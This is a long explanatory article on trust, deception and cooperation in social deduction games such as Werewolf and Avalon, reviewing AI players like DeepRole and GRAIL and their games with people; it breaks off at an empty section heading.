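# People and AI agents in social deduction games: cooperation, deception and trust

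## What is a social deduction game, and what does trust mean in one?

In a social deduction game, players try to uncover each other's secret role or team, mostly by talking, voting and watching what others do. The best known is Mafia, which Dimitry Davidoff created in 1986 as a psychology student at Moscow State University. Many groups play it as Werewolf, with the same rules and a different story. Later examples include Avalon, Secret Hitler, Blood on the Clocktower and the video game Among Us, in which a crew does chores while impostors among them kill and sabotage. Researchers now have AI players play these games, sometimes with people, because winning requires picking out allies from a group that contains liars. A mixed game has at least one human player and at least one AI player.

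### One round of Werewolf

Seven people sit in a circle: Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev, Eli, Farah and Gus. A moderator, who does not play, deals each of them a secret role card. Ben and Farah are werewolves. Chloe is the seer (called the detective in Mafia), a villager who may check one player every night. The other four are plain villagers.

At night everyone closes their eyes. The moderator tells the werewolves to open theirs, so Ben and Farah learn who their partner is, and they silently agree to kill Gus. Then Chloe opens her eyes and points at Ben, and the moderator nods to show that he is a werewolf.

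In the morning the moderator announces that Gus is dead and turns over his card. The six survivors talk until a majority, here four, agrees on someone to vote out. Chloe knows the most useful fact but has no safe way to use it. The village will vote without it unless she speaks up, but then the werewolves will know whom to kill next, and Ben can reply that he is the seer and that he checked Chloe and found she is a werewolf. A public statement like this about one's own secret role, true or false, is called a role claim.

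Suppose the village believes Ben. Chloe leaves the game, the werewolves kill another villager that night, and two werewolves now face two villagers. Under the usual rules, the werewolves have won, because they win once they equal the villagers in number. The villagers win only by voting out every werewolf, so in a game of this size the village has to vote out a werewolf on each of the first two days. Some groups add a doctor who can save a victim, some start by day, and some keep the cards of the dead hidden. These choices change the odds a good deal.

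### One round of Avalon

Avalon came out in 2012 as a variant of Don Eskridge's game *The Resistance*. No player is eliminated, so everyone plays to the end. With five players, three are Good and two are Evil, and the Evil players know who each other are. The group sends teams on up to five missions. Good wins if three missions succeed, and Evil wins if three fail.

Suppose Ana leads first. The opening mission takes two people, and she proposes herself and Ben. All five players discuss the team, then vote on it openly and at the same time. Approval takes a majority, so a tie counts as a rejection. After a rejection, the lead passes to the next player, and Evil wins the game if five teams in a row are rejected. If the players approve this team, Ana and Ben each hand in a card face down. Good players must play Success, while Evil players may play Success or Fail. Someone shuffles the cards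 and turns them over, revealing one Success and one Fail. A single Fail makes the mission fail, except on the fourth mission in games of seven or more players, where it takes two.

Ana now knows that Ben is Evil, because she knows her own card. Dev, who is Good and stayed behind, can't be sure. Before the mission he faced six possible Evil pairs among the other four players, and each player had a 50% chance of being Evil. The failure rules out only the pair made up of the two other players who stayed behind. Ana and Ben each appear in three of the five remaining pairs, so Dev should now put each of them at 60%. Ana can tell him that she played Success, but Ben will claim the same.

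One Good player, Merlin, starts the game knowing who the Evil players are. Merlin has to use this knowledge carefully, because if Good completes three missions, an Evil player called the Assassin gets one guess at Merlin's identity, and a correct guess wins the game for Evil. If Merlin had warned Ana about Ben too confidently, the mission might have succeeded, but the Assassin might then have guessed who Merlin was.

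### Why talk is cheap

Both games set an informed minority, whose members usually know one another, against an uninformed majority, most of whose members know only their own role. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which computes optimal play for complete five- and six-player versions of Avalon, identifies communication as the main difficulty. Members of the majority want to share what they know with teammates and keep it from opponents, but they cannot tell them apart. A password would solve the problem if the villagers could agree on one that the werewolves did not know. But they cannot agree on one before the cards are dealt, because nobody knows yet who the villagers will be, and afterwards the werewolves would hear any password they proposed.

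Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free to send, not binding and impossible to verify. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that listeners should ignore such messages and the view that communication generally leads to good outcomes. Much depends on whether the speaker and listener want the same thing, which is what a listener in Werewolf is trying to find out.

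Werewolves can make any claim a villager can make. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) proves a strong version of this for a game with one mafioso and one detective. The mafioso does best by following the same procedure as the villagers during the day and killing at random at night. The villagers' best strategy relies on cryptography rather than conversation. The players pool encrypted messages so that nobody can tell who sent which, and the detective's message contains a digital key. The detective can later use that key to sign an accusation. Because no one can forge the signature, the other players can believe the detective's role claim, which would not be credible on its own without such a system.

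Brand's analysis also shows how much the value of a lie depends on the game's set-up. Under this strategy, with one mafioso and at least five players, a false claim to be the detective always loses, because the villagers can vote out the two rival claimants on successive days. In Ana's circle, with two werewolves and six players left, the village had no day to spare for a wrong vote, so Ben's lie was a good move.

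Without digital signatures, players at a table can judge each other by actions that have more consequences than words, such as an open vote or a Fail card that only two players could have played. They can also watch for slips, because people hesitate and contradict themselves when they lie. Most of the skill in these games is in catching these slips.

### Lying by agreement

Players know all this when they sit down. Dized's *The Resistance*, an online rulebook for Avalon, lets players tell the truth about their secret information, lie or mislead about it, or refuse to discuss it. They may not show their card, or prove that they hold it by describing the artwork, because proof would make trickery impossible. The Blood on the Clocktower Wiki's *Rules Explanation*, the game's official rule sheet, says that evil players "should definitely be lying" and that everyone should treat the others with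 respect.

A false role claim is therefore a legitimate move, like a feint in fencing, and the person it fools has no grounds for complaint. This applies to both human and AI players, although people dispute what an AI's lies inside a game imply about its honesty elsewhere. AI players also raise a question about what players have agreed to that didn't arise when everyone was human. Ana has agreed to hear lies about who is a werewolf, but it is much less clear that this agreement covers lies about whether Farah is a person.

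### What it means to trust another player

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) defines trust as "voluntary exposure to risk based on beliefs about another agent". The idea comes from the Trust Game, a standard experiment in behavioural economics. One player has $10 and sends any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to give back. In the pooled human results that the paper uses as a benchmark, the second player returned about 37% of the tripled amount on average. Trusting the second player was therefore slightly profitable on average, returning roughly $1.12 for each dollar sent, but the first player could still lose everything they sent.

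The definition applies directly to social deduction games. When Ana put Ben on her team, she risked a loss based on her belief about which side he was on. A belief here means either the probability that a particular player is on the secret team or a probability for each possible assignment of roles. Under this definition, a player who already knows someone's role isn't trusting them. Farah's vote alongside Ben looks like trust to an observer, but she knows his card, so she is only cooperating with him.

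Researchers measure trust in two ways. Behavioural trust shows in an act that exposes a player to loss, such as approving a teammate or following their vote. Reported trust is what people state in a questionnaire or rating. The two can differ. Yan and colleagues note that people may report distrust of an AI while still relying on its output. In Avalon, a Good player will approve almost anybody after four rejected teams, because a fifth rejection loses the game, so that vote is weak evidence of trust.

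Trust, by either measure, helps when it is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with how reliable and well-intentioned the other party is. More trust is not always better, since a Good player who approves every team will lose, as will one who approves none. Calibration can be checked over many games. If Dev gives each of many players a 60% chance of being Evil, about 60% of them should turn out to be Evil.

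Reliability and good intentions both matter when the other party is an AI. Yan and colleagues say researchers have mostly treated trust in AI as a matter of ability and reliability, on the assumption that a machine has no intentions to worry about. They think that assumption is increasingly outdated. It doesn't hold in Werewolf, where an AI player dealt a werewolf card works against the villagers and harms their chances more the better it plays.

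In a mixed game, a person may be unsure both whose side a player is on and whether that player is a machine. If the moderator deals the cards at random, the two are independent, so learning that Farah is an AI should not change Ana's estimate of how likely Farah is to be a werewolf. In practice, people can easily confuse the two because they judge both from the same evidence. A stilted answer or an odd pause might come from a liar or from a program that always responds that way. Disclosure, which means telling people that an AI is present or which player it is, removes only the uncertainty about who is a machine.

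### What chance alone would give

To judge whether a player has insight, we need to know how often a random guess would be right. In a seven-player game with two werewolves, a villager can accuse six other players, two of whom are werewolves, so a random accusation is right one time in three.

The figure changes as the game goes on. Once Gus is dead and his card is face up, Ana has five suspects left, who form ten possible pairs of werewolves, and each person's chance of being a werewolf rises to 40%. Then Chloe and Ben both claim to be the seer. If Ana assumes that one of them is telling the truth and the other is a werewolf, six pairs remain possible. The chance rises to 50% each for Chloe and Ben, and falls to one in three each for Dev, Eli and Farah. Ana has learned something from cheap talk alone, but she still doesn't know which of the two to vote for.

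Chance levels also differ from game to game. In five-player Avalon, a Good player with no special knowledge is right half the time by guessing, so 50% accuracy shows no skill. At the start of the seven-player Werewolf game, 50% would be well above chance.

Win rates need the same care. Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, worked out how often the mafia wins if every vote falls on a random player and there are no special roles. Write $W(v,m)$ for its chance when a day begins with $v$ villagers and $m$ mafiosi. Each day and night together remove two players. The night always takes a villager, and the day takes a villager with probability $v/(v+m)$ and a mafioso otherwise, which gives

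$$W(v,m)=\frac{v\,W(v-2,m)+m\,W(v-1,m-1)}{v+m}$$

The mafia's chance of winning is 0 when no mafia remain and 1 when they outnumber the villagers. Villagers can make the vote random by adding up numbers that everyone calls out, and the mafia can make it random by behaving just like villagers, so neither side can do better than random voting if nobody's behaviour gives anything away.

For seven players, the formula gives a lone mafioso a 46% chance of winning and a pair 77%. If the game opens with a night, as Ana's did, and the werewolves win once they equal the other players in number, the pair's chance rises to 92%, because random votes must hit one werewolf among six players and then the other among four. Adding players can raise or lower the mafia's chances. Migdał found that a single mafioso wins 37.5% of the time among four players and 40.6% among nine, since an odd total favours the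 mafia. A special role can matter more than any of these factors. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, showed that in large groups without detectives, the two sides are evenly matched when the mafia numbers about the square root of the total number of players. With even one detective, the mafia must be a fixed share of all players for the sides to be evenly matched.

So a win rate is hard to interpret on its own. In groups of seven with two werewolves, no seer and a daytime start, random voting would give the villagers a 23% win rate and the werewolves 77%. An AI player that wins 60% of its games as a werewolf has therefore done worse than its baseline, while the villagers, who won the other 40%, have done far better than theirs. Averaging over roles hides this, because a player is a villager in five games out of seven. Even the right baseline is for a whole team, and the AI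 may be only one member of it. It is more informative to compare games with the same role, group size and rules, changing only who plays in the AI's seat.

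## Can an AI that never speaks be a good teammate?

In *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues at MIT and Harvard (2019) put an AI player called DeepRole into five-player games of Avalon on ProAvalon, a website where enthusiasts play and talk by typing. They compared how often DeepRole won with how often a person won in the same seat. DeepRole neither wrote nor read messages, so it could help its teammates only by proposing teams, voting and playing mission cards.

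The paper keeps the names from the original *Resistance* game, so Good players are the Resistance and Evil players are spies.

### How DeepRole plans

DeepRole learned by self-play, playing every role against copies of itself, without data from human games. Its learning method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), came from poker, where programs built on it had already beaten professionals. CFR starts with an arbitrary strategy for every player. For each decision a player might face, it calculates how much better that player would have done by always taking a particular option there, given how everyone else was playing. This difference is the option's regret. On the next pass, the program gives more probability to options with high regret, and it repeats the process hundreds of times or more.

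If spies play Fail on every first mission, the Resistance copies adapt by suspecting everyone on a failed team and clearing everyone on a successful one. A spy who had played Success would then have joined later missions with a clean record, so the regret for Success grows and spies start to mix the two cards, without anyone having to program them to lie low. A successful mission is then weaker evidence that its team is loyal, and the Resistance copies have to adjust in turn.

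In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this process provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. MIT News' *Bot can beat humans in multiplayer hidden-role games* describes it as one that at worst ties against any opponent. This guarantee does not carry over to Avalon, which has more than two players. Serrino and colleagues note that CFR need not reach an equilibrium in such games, so they had to find out by experiment whether it would play well.

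Avalon is also too big for CFR to search in full. By the paper's estimate, players in the five-player game can face at least 10<sup>56</sup> distinguishable situations, more than chess has positions. DeepRole therefore searches only as far as the next team proposal and uses a neural network to estimate each player's prospects from there. It has 45 of these value networks, one for each combination of missions already won (none, one or two), missions lost (none, one or two) and proposal number within the round (one to five).

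Serrino and colleagues trained the networks backwards from the end of the game. When two missions have been won, two lost and the fifth proposal is on the table, the game has to end in that round, so CFR can solve the position without estimating what happens later. The researchers trained the network for that stage on these solutions. They then used it to estimate how the rest of the game would turn out while CFR solved the stage before, and repeated the process back to the opening. They generated 120,000 random positions for each network, and the whole process took about two days on 480 processor cores.

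### How it works out who is a spy

DeepRole keeps a probability for every possible assignment of roles. Any of the five players can be Merlin, any of the other four the Assassin and any of the remaining three the second spy, which makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 assignments. Write $\rho$ for one assignment and $h$ for everything that has happened in public. The belief is then

$$b(\rho\mid h)\;\propto\;b(\rho)\,\bigl(1-\mathbb{1}\{h\vdash\neg\rho\}\bigr)\prod_{i=1}^{5}\pi_i\bigl(I_i(h,\rho)\bigr)$$

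The prior, $b(\rho)$, is 1/60 for every assignment because the cards are random. The bracket equals 0 if the history rules out the assignment and 1 otherwise. The product multiplies the five players' probabilities of making the moves they made, given what each would know under that assignment. The sign $\propto$ means that the program then rescales the 60 numbers to add up to one.

The bracket is needed because the algorithm calculates each player's likelihood separately, so an impossible assignment can get a likelihood above zero. Suppose two players go on a mission that fails, and an assignment makes both of them loyal. Under that assignment, each player considered alone is certain to have played Success, and neither calculation accounts for the Fail card that turned up. Serrino and colleagues also tested a version without this deduction step and with a less specialised network, and it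 was the weakest of the variants they compared.

Suppose player 1, like Dev earlier, is a plain member of the Resistance, and players 2 and 3 have gone on a mission that failed. Five of the six possible pairs of spies remain, so player 2 is a spy with probability 3/5 and player 4 with probability 2/5.

The likelihood then refines them. This example assumes that a spy on a mission plays Fail 70% of the time, and that exactly one Fail card appeared. If players 2 and 3 are both spies, the chance of exactly one Fail is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If only one of them is a spy, as in the other four pairs, the chance is 0.7. The five weights add up to 0.42 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.22. The probability of being a spy is now (0.42 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3.22, or about 0.57, for player 2 and 1.4 / 3.22, or about 0.43, for player 4. Seeing only one Fail card slightly lowers the suspicion on the two players who went, because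 two spies would often have played two.

Votes can change these probabilities more than the cards did. Suppose player 4, who has said nothing and played no card, voted for that team. Suppose also that spies approve a team with their partner on it 90% of the time, while loyal players approve it 60% of the time. Leaving the other votes aside, player 4's chance of being a spy rises from 43% to 54%, almost level with the two who went on the failed mission, and player 5's drops to 36%.

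The 70%, 90% and 60% are made up for the example. DeepRole takes the corresponding numbers from its own CFR strategy, so it interprets other players' moves as if they played the way it does. The belief is public, meaning that it represents what an outsider could infer from the moves, and DeepRole adds what it knows from its own card. The program can use the same calculation to estimate how its moves look to others. Serrino told MIT News that after a two-player mission fails with the bot on it, the bot probably won't propose that pair again, since the others know that one of the two is a spy.

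This method of reading players can work with people, even though they do not play like copies of DeepRole. When DeepRole was a Resistance player among four people, its belief moved quickly towards the true pair of spies in games where three missions succeeded, but it often reached the wrong belief in games where three missions failed. Serrino and colleagues also fed it the moves from all-human games, as seen by one of the Resistance players, and its estimates improved as those games went on. Human votes and team choices evidently carry information that a program can use without training on human games.

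### Games with people

Serrino and colleagues collected 2,189 games that mixed people with one or more DeepRole players. The people knew which players were DeepRole and could chat freely, as Blum (2019) also reports in *Friend or foe?* The comparison most relevant to teamwork is between four people playing with DeepRole and four people playing with a fifth person.

| Role of the fifth player | DeepRole wins | A person wins | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap |
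|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 60.0% (80 games) | 48.1% | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| Resistance | 51.4% (37 games) | 40.3% | 11.1 | 8.3 |
| Spy | 67.4% (43 games) | 59.7% | 7.7 | 7.3 |

The win rates and their standard errors, which measure how far a figure might stray by luck, come from the paper. The last column combines the two standard errors for each row by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. A gap of less than about two combined standard errors could easily be chance. The overall gap is 2.1 standard errors, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 23 points. The Resistance gap is only 1.3 standard errors and the spy gap 1.0, so neither would be convincing by itself.

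Even the overall gap is less certain than it looks, because DeepRole was a spy more often than random dealing would usually make it, and spies win more often in this pool. Two players in five are spies, so we would expect about 32 spy games in 80, but DeepRole had 43. If we weight its non-spy and spy win rates 60/40, DeepRole wins 57.8% and the gap shrinks to 9.7 points, or 1.7 standard errors. The 95% range then runs from about 2 points worse than a person to 21 points better.

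A less important oddity is that the human baseline's 1,675 results match 335 all-human games counted once for each of the five seats. The three Resistance players in a game win or lose together, so their results are not independent, and the baseline's standard error should be nearer 2.7 points than the published 1.5. This hardly changes the comparison, because most of the uncertainty comes from DeepRole's 80 games. About 200 such games would have given a four-in-five chance of detecting a ten-point advantage.

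The opposite comparison rests on far more data. Among four DeepRole players, a fifth DeepRole won 46.9% of the time and a person 38.8%. This gap of 8.1 points is more than five standard errors. DeepRole also did better in each role, winning 34.4% against 25.6% for the Resistance and 65.6% against 57.8% as a spy. But the other four players play exactly as a fifth DeepRole expects, whereas to a person they are strangers who ignore everything the person types. The result therefore shows that people did worse than DeepRole in games made up mostly of DeepRole players, but it is weak evidence of how much DeepRole helps in games made up mostly of people.

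The games were not a randomised trial. They took place on a public website, and people who chose to play with a bot may have differed from those in the all-human games. Everyone also knew which player was the bot, which may have changed how they treated it. Serrino and colleagues describe the people as avid players but could not measure their absolute skill. Eighty games are too few to support MIT News's statement that DeepRole "consistently outperformed human players" or Blum's description of its play as superhuman. The data do make it unlikely that DeepRole was a much worse teammate than a typical person on the site. That is still a striking result, because DeepRole could not answer an accusation or tell anyone what it had inferred.

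Talk may still matter in Avalon. Four of the five players could chat, and whatever they persuaded each other of would have shown up in their votes, which DeepRole could observe. It may therefore have benefited from the conversation without reading it. Being the one silent player in a group that talks is much easier than playing in a group where nobody does.

### Did anyone trust it?

DeepRole's win rate shows that it was useful, but nobody measured whether people trusted it. Serrino and colleagues gave the players no questionnaire, and they counted wins rather than how often people approved a team that included DeepRole. A fair measure of behavioural trust would compare that approval rate with the rate for a human player with the same mission record, leaving out fifth proposals, which the Resistance has to approve anyway. The published version of the paper links to the code and data, so somebody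 could still try this comparison.

The two games the paper describes in detail suggest that players' usefulness to their team may not have matched how much their teammates trusted them. In one, a plain Resistance player had worked out who the spies were after three missions. He then watched teammates vote down teams he knew had no spies, and said on his recording how exasperating this was. The Resistance won, and the player who had kept rejecting good teams turned out to be Merlin. Serrino and colleagues interpret those votes as a deliberate attempt to hide Merlin's identity from the Assassin. In the other game, a human Merlin proposed one spy-free team after another, and a DeepRole Assassin correctly identified him.

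West and Fendt (2025), in *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance*, take a less favorable view of those rejected teams. They built their own system on top of DeepRole and found that it stalls in the same way when it is a plain Resistance player with nothing to hide. It stalls even when everyone can already see who the spies are and a sensible Assassin would learn nothing from the delay. Sometimes it rejects the fifth proposal, which means the spies win. West and Fendt call DeepRole's deductions very impressive and its habits frustrating. Self-play may be the cause. If copies of DeepRole nearly always approve the right team in the end, stalling has little effect on their results, so training does little to discourage it.

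Research on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, shows how much such habits can matter to a human partner. Players cannot see their own cards and communicate only through a small number of permitted hints, so the AI, like DeepRole, cannot win anyone over through conversation. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 241 people each play four games with each of two AI partners and rate both as teammates. Each rating was the sum of six answers, including one about whether the person trusted the bot to do the right thing. The team's score correlated only weakly with this rating, at 0.35. When a bot that moved at random was excluded, the correlation fell to 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

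People seemed to react more strongly to moves that looked senseless. Siu and colleagues gave them a button to press whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed a card play by the bot, 43% were for a card it should have known was unplayable. The agent that scored best with other AI partners was among the worst on this measure, and people rated it about the same as a simple rule-based bot. In Avalon, voting down a team that everyone knows has no spies is the same sort of move. It can make a loyal player look like a spy, whereas a bad move in Hanabi, which has no traitors, only makes a partner look incompetent.

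*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents two questionnaires, one about how cooperative a partner seems and one about whether the pair feels like a team, using data from 409 people in three studies. In one study, people played Hanabi with a human partner, a rule-based agent and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Similar ratings from the ProAvalon players could show whether they were glad to have DeepRole on their team, in addition to whether they won with it.

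### What language could add

In theory, communication could help the Resistance a lot. Carminati and colleagues calculated that in five-player Avalon with Merlin, the Resistance can win two games in three against the best possible opponents if players can also send each other private messages. With no special roles, it can win three in ten. Five silent DeepRole players won 34.4% of their games as the Resistance, and five people with public chat won 40.3%. These results are not strictly comparable with the calculated ones, which assume private messages and perfect play, because the games had neither. But a Resistance that could communicate well could improve a lot.

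West and Fendt made DeepRole talk without changing how it played. Their program, Avalocution, has about 100 sentence templates, each tied to a belief and a level of confidence. A bot must be at least 90% sure that a team has no spies before it says so, but only 30% sure to say "wow, interesting pick." It avoids repeating itself and prefers sentences whose confidence level is close to its own. Every bot talks as if it were an ordinary Resistance player, whatever its role, so Merlin and the spies hide what they know.

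Thirty students each played three games as the only person among these bots. Afterwards, 73% agreed that the bots' remarks had influenced their team choices and votes, and 90% that the remarks made the game more fun. This is weak evidence that speech made the bots better teammates, because no group played with silent bots for comparison and the survey recorded impressions rather than game results. Only one of the students had played more than 25 games of Avalon. The bots also could not understand or answer the students. When asked what to improve, 63% wanted bots that could do both, and several said the game felt more like a logic puzzle than a social game.

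Large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text, can speak and understand what others say, but early ones had trouble with what DeepRole did well. *AvalonBench* (2023) reports that LLM agents did very poorly against simple scripted strategies when nobody could talk. With discussion, they became quite good at deducing who was who, but as ordinary Resistance players they still failed to use those deductions to make good decisions. In *Cooperation on the Fly* (2023), an agent running on GPT-4 made statements in the discussion that contradicted facts every player had seen, whereas DeepRole's formula would have given such a contradiction a probability of zero.

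Newer models play far better but still have difficulty keeping track of evidence over a whole game. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 as the opponent, found that LLMs without extra help often struggled to keep their beliefs consistent from round to round in Avalon. It addressed this by converting the game history into a structured record before the model chose a move, and by giving the model separate skills for each phase. This approach resembles DeepRole's use of a table of 60 assignments. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) also combined explicit probabilities with a language model, and tested its talking agents in games with people.

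Language-using agents can also remember individual players. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) had LLM agents play Avalon repeatedly with the same group and carry memories from one game to the next. The agents developed reputations that depended on role. For instance, they noted that a certain player was aggressive when Evil and cautious when Good. In DeepRole's formula, such a memory would change the likelihood but not the prior, because roles are dealt at random each game. The same vote can mean different things depending on whether the player is cautious or reckless. DeepRole keeps no record of individual players, so a person who misled it as a spy in one game could mislead it in the same way in the next.

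## What changes when the AI teammate can talk?

DeepRole could work out who the spies were but couldn't tell other players, and the early LLM agents that could talk lost track of the evidence. GRAIL (Graph Reasoning Agent Informed through Language) uses a probability model to work out who is Evil and an LLM to talk. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues introduced it in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, first released in 2025, and tested it in games with people. GRAIL plays only as Good, in a six-player version of Avalon with four Good players, two Evil players and no Merlin or Assassin.

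### A puzzle about Eve

The paper opens with a puzzle. Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave and Eve are playing, and two of them are Evil. A mission with Alice and Bob fails, and then so does one with Carol and Dave. If an Evil player on a mission plays Fail 70% of the time, how likely is each person to be Evil?

Each failed mission had at least one Evil player on it. No player was on both missions, and there are only two Evil players, so each mission had exactly one and Eve must be Good. Four pairs remain possible: Alice and Carol, Alice and Dave, Bob and Carol, or Bob and Dave. The chance that both missions fail is 0.7 × 0.7 for every pair, so the 70% doesn't affect the answer and the four pairs are equally likely. Each of the four people is in two of the pairs, so each is Evil with probability 50%.

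DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, an LLM that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its two smaller versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both missed that Eve could not be Evil. The paper's sample wrong answer gives every player a 50% chance of being Evil, which would add up to two and a half Evil players. Larger models solved the puzzle, but Rahimirad and colleagues report that these models also struggled once games grew longer and players started talking.

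### How GRAIL forms a belief

GRAIL stores its estimates of the players' roles in a factor graph, a network that connects each player's role to the rules and evidence that bear on it. One part of the graph assigns zero probability to any combination of roles that doesn't have exactly two Evil players. The other parts use the teams, votes and mission results so far to estimate how likely each player is to be Evil.

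Those estimates come from a small neural network trained on the moves in more than 100,000 online games, most of them from ProAvalon, the site where DeepRole played. DeepRole judged a vote by how often its own strategy would have cast it, whereas GRAIL's network learned how human Evil players had voted. Far fewer games would have been enough, since the network's performance levelled off somewhere between 2,500 and 5,000.

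The network assesses each player separately, and the graph then makes these assessments consistent with each other using max-product belief propagation. For each player, it compares the most plausible set of roles in which that player is Evil with the most plausible set in which they are Good. As a made-up example, suppose GRAIL is player 1, and the network gives player 2 a 70% chance of being Evil, player 3 60%, player 4 30%, and players 5 and 6 20% each. The most plausible Evil pair is players 2 and 3, with a weight of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.188. The best pair without player 2 is players 3 and 4, with a weight of 0.035. GRAIL's belief that player 2 is Evil is then 0.188 / (0.188 + 0.035), or 84%. The same steps give 78% for player 3, 22% for player 4 and 14% for each of the others.

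Adding up the weights of all ten possible pairs, instead of comparing only the best ones, would put player 2 at 77%, so max-product makes GRAIL overconfident in this example.

The LLM has two jobs. First it reads the chat and says, for each player, whether GRAIL's suspicion should go up, go down or stay the same. GRAIL turns that answer into a prior probability that player $j$ is Evil:

$$p(r_j=1)=\begin{cases}0.5+\beta & \text{if the answer is "higher"}\\0.5-\beta & \text{if it is "lower"}\\0.5 & \text{if it is "same"}\end{cases}$$

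$\beta$ sets how much the chat counts. It starts near zero and grows over the game as players gain more information. If the prior combines with the other evidence by Bayes' rule, $\beta=0.05$ multiplies the odds that a player is Evil by about 1.2, and $\beta=0.25$ triples them. The LLM doesn't set the probability itself because LLMs are often unreliable with numbers.

Its second job is to write GRAIL's messages. It receives the current beliefs, the chat and the mission record, along with instructions to type like a college student and to sound unsure when a belief is close to 50%. It does not choose GRAIL's moves. Under a fixed rule, GRAIL always approves the first team and approves later teams only if its belief about every member is below 50%.

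### What listening adds

Rahimirad and colleagues removed each part in turn and played 40 games with each version, using Llama 3.1 models of three sizes. The full agent won 98% of its games with the largest model (405 billion parameters), 72% with the middle one (70 billion) and 78% with the smallest (8 billion). When its beliefs came only from the chat, it won 42%, 18% and 2%. When it ignored the chat and used only the graph, it won about 60% at every size according to the paper's chart, although the figure for the smallest model is 75% in the text.

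Using the chat therefore helped a great deal when the model interpreted it well. With a weaker model, relying on the chat too heavily can reduce accuracy. As $\beta$ rose from 0.05 to 0.25, the accuracy of GRAIL's beliefs fell from 0.89 to 0.76 with the smallest model and barely changed with the largest.

Against four kinds of AI opponent, GRAIL won 60 of 80 games and full-size DeepSeek-R1 won 57, which is effectively a tie. But GRAIL generated only about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) per game, compared with roughly 45,000 for the reasoning agents.

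In another test, one well-informed player made little difference alone. The researchers filled the four Good seats with different mixes of GRAIL and ReCon, an LLM agent that works through several prompts each turn. Four ReCon agents won 8 of 40 games. With one GRAIL agent the team won 9, with two it won 17, with three 26 and with four 27.

The voting rule may explain this. A team needs four approvals out of six, so three players who agree can block any team they distrust. One player who knows the answer has to persuade the others, and GRAIL evidently didn't persuade ReCon.

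### The trial with people

In the human trial, 44 student volunteers played in a computer lab in groups of three. In each game, two of them were Evil, and the third was Good and had three AI teammates. One group was a person short, so a fourth AI player took the seat. Each group played once with GRAIL and once with agents running on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and the order alternated between groups.

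The researchers didn't tell participants that some players were AI. They ran two groups at the same time, so six people sat in the room for what looked like one six-player game. They also delayed the AI players' messages by five to seven seconds to imitate typing. Participants learned of the deception afterwards, but whether studies should conceal AI players at all is a separate question.

The Good team won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (27%). The paper reports a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Its statistics are consistent with Good winning only with GRAIL in eight groups and only with o4-mini in two. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least that favourable to GRAIL would occur about 5.5% of the time (56 in 1,024). Counting equally lopsided splits in either direction doubles this to 11%. GRAIL was probably the better agent,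 but 15 pairs of games are too few to be sure.

The opposition was also fairly weak. DeepSeek-R1 would have been a harder test, since it won 71% of its games against other AI agents, compared with 40% for o4-mini. But it was too slow and unreliable to play with people, averaging 85 seconds per turn. Both models are far behind those of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer ones.

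The abstract calls GRAIL the "first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study", and the version published in July 2026 keeps that claim. The team that beat the human Evil players consisted of three GRAIL agents and a person. The three agents work from the same public record, so they will usually vote alike, and three votes are enough to block a proposed team. The trial had no all-human Good team for comparison, and 10 wins out of 15 is compatible with a true win rate from about 42% to 85%. The trial also had no silent version of GRAIL, so it can't show how much of the result came from talking.

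### Who found its comments helpful?

After each game, people rated the Good players from 1 to 5 on whether they had contributed to the team's success and whether their comments had helped the team. GRAIL scored clearly higher than o4-mini on both questions. It also scored higher than human players on both, but the difference was significant only for helpful comments (p = 0.035), not for contribution (p = 0.105). The abstract's claim of "higher qualitative ratings than both reasoning baselines and human teammates" is therefore too strong for contribution. The wording in the discussion of the results, that GRAIL "approaches human-level performance", is more careful.

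Even the result for comments looks shaky. Each game had only one human Good player, so only the Evil players could rate a human on the Good side. Their average ratings in the appendix are 3.88 for GRAIL's comments and 3.57 for the human players' comments. That gap is about 1.3 standard errors, which would normally give a p-value near 0.1. A chart in the 2025 version shows a lower human average, 3.30, which fits the published p-value better, but the paper doesn't explain why the two human averages differ.

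It also matters who preferred GRAIL to o4-mini. The table shows how each group rated the AI players' comments.

| Who gave the rating | GRAIL | o4-mini | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil players, its opponents (30 ratings) | 3.88 | 2.95 | 0.93 |
| Good players, its allies (14 ratings) | 3.69 | 3.40 | 0.29 |

The opponents' gap is nearly four standard errors, while the allies' gap is less than one. The allies may have had a preference too small to detect with 14 ratings. But the two groups could also be expected to differ, because Evil players know everyone's role and can recognise a correct accusation immediately, while Good players have to decide whether to trust the accuser. GRAIL's correct accusations may therefore have impressed its opponents more than the Good players it was trying to help.

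GRAIL had more trouble with human opponents. Against AI players, its beliefs became confident and correct by the later rounds. Against people, they still favored the right answer but never became as confident. The chat also affected its beliefs more in games against people. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people were better at deception than the LLM agents. The AI players' instructions may also have contributed, because they made playing Fail the default for an Evil player, and a player who nearly always sabotages missions is easy to catch.

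### Agreeing with the wrong people

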